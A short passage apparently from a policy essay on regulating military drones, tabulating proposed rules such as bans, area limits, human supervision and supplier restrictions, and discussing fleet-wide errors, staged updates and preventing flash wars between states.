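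| Rule | What it would help prevent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on unpredictable weapons | Harmful learning in service, untested swarm behaviour | Hidden errors in a model that testers think they understand |
| Ban on weapons that target people | Mistaking civilians for soldiers, cheap mass killing | A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank |
| Limits on area and time | Encounters with unfamiliar scenes, long chains of false reports | Errors inside the limits |
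| Human supervision | Single errors, slow escalation | Failures too fast or too numerous for the staff, lost links |
| Suppliers' bans | Language models that direct attacks or plan for a swarm | Models that armies train themselves |

None of these rules deals directly with a fault shared by a whole fleet, since a thousand drones could make the same mistake while each stayed within its legal limits on area and time. A rule requiring updates to be released in stages would help against faulty ones. Armies could adopt it without a treaty, since it would protect their own campaigns as well as civilians.

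A rule against flash wars would have to bind both sides. It could require them to keep armed drones a fixed distance from a border, or to set up a direct line between the commanders who can order a ceasefire. Any such rule agreed in Geneva would need the consent of Russia and the United States.
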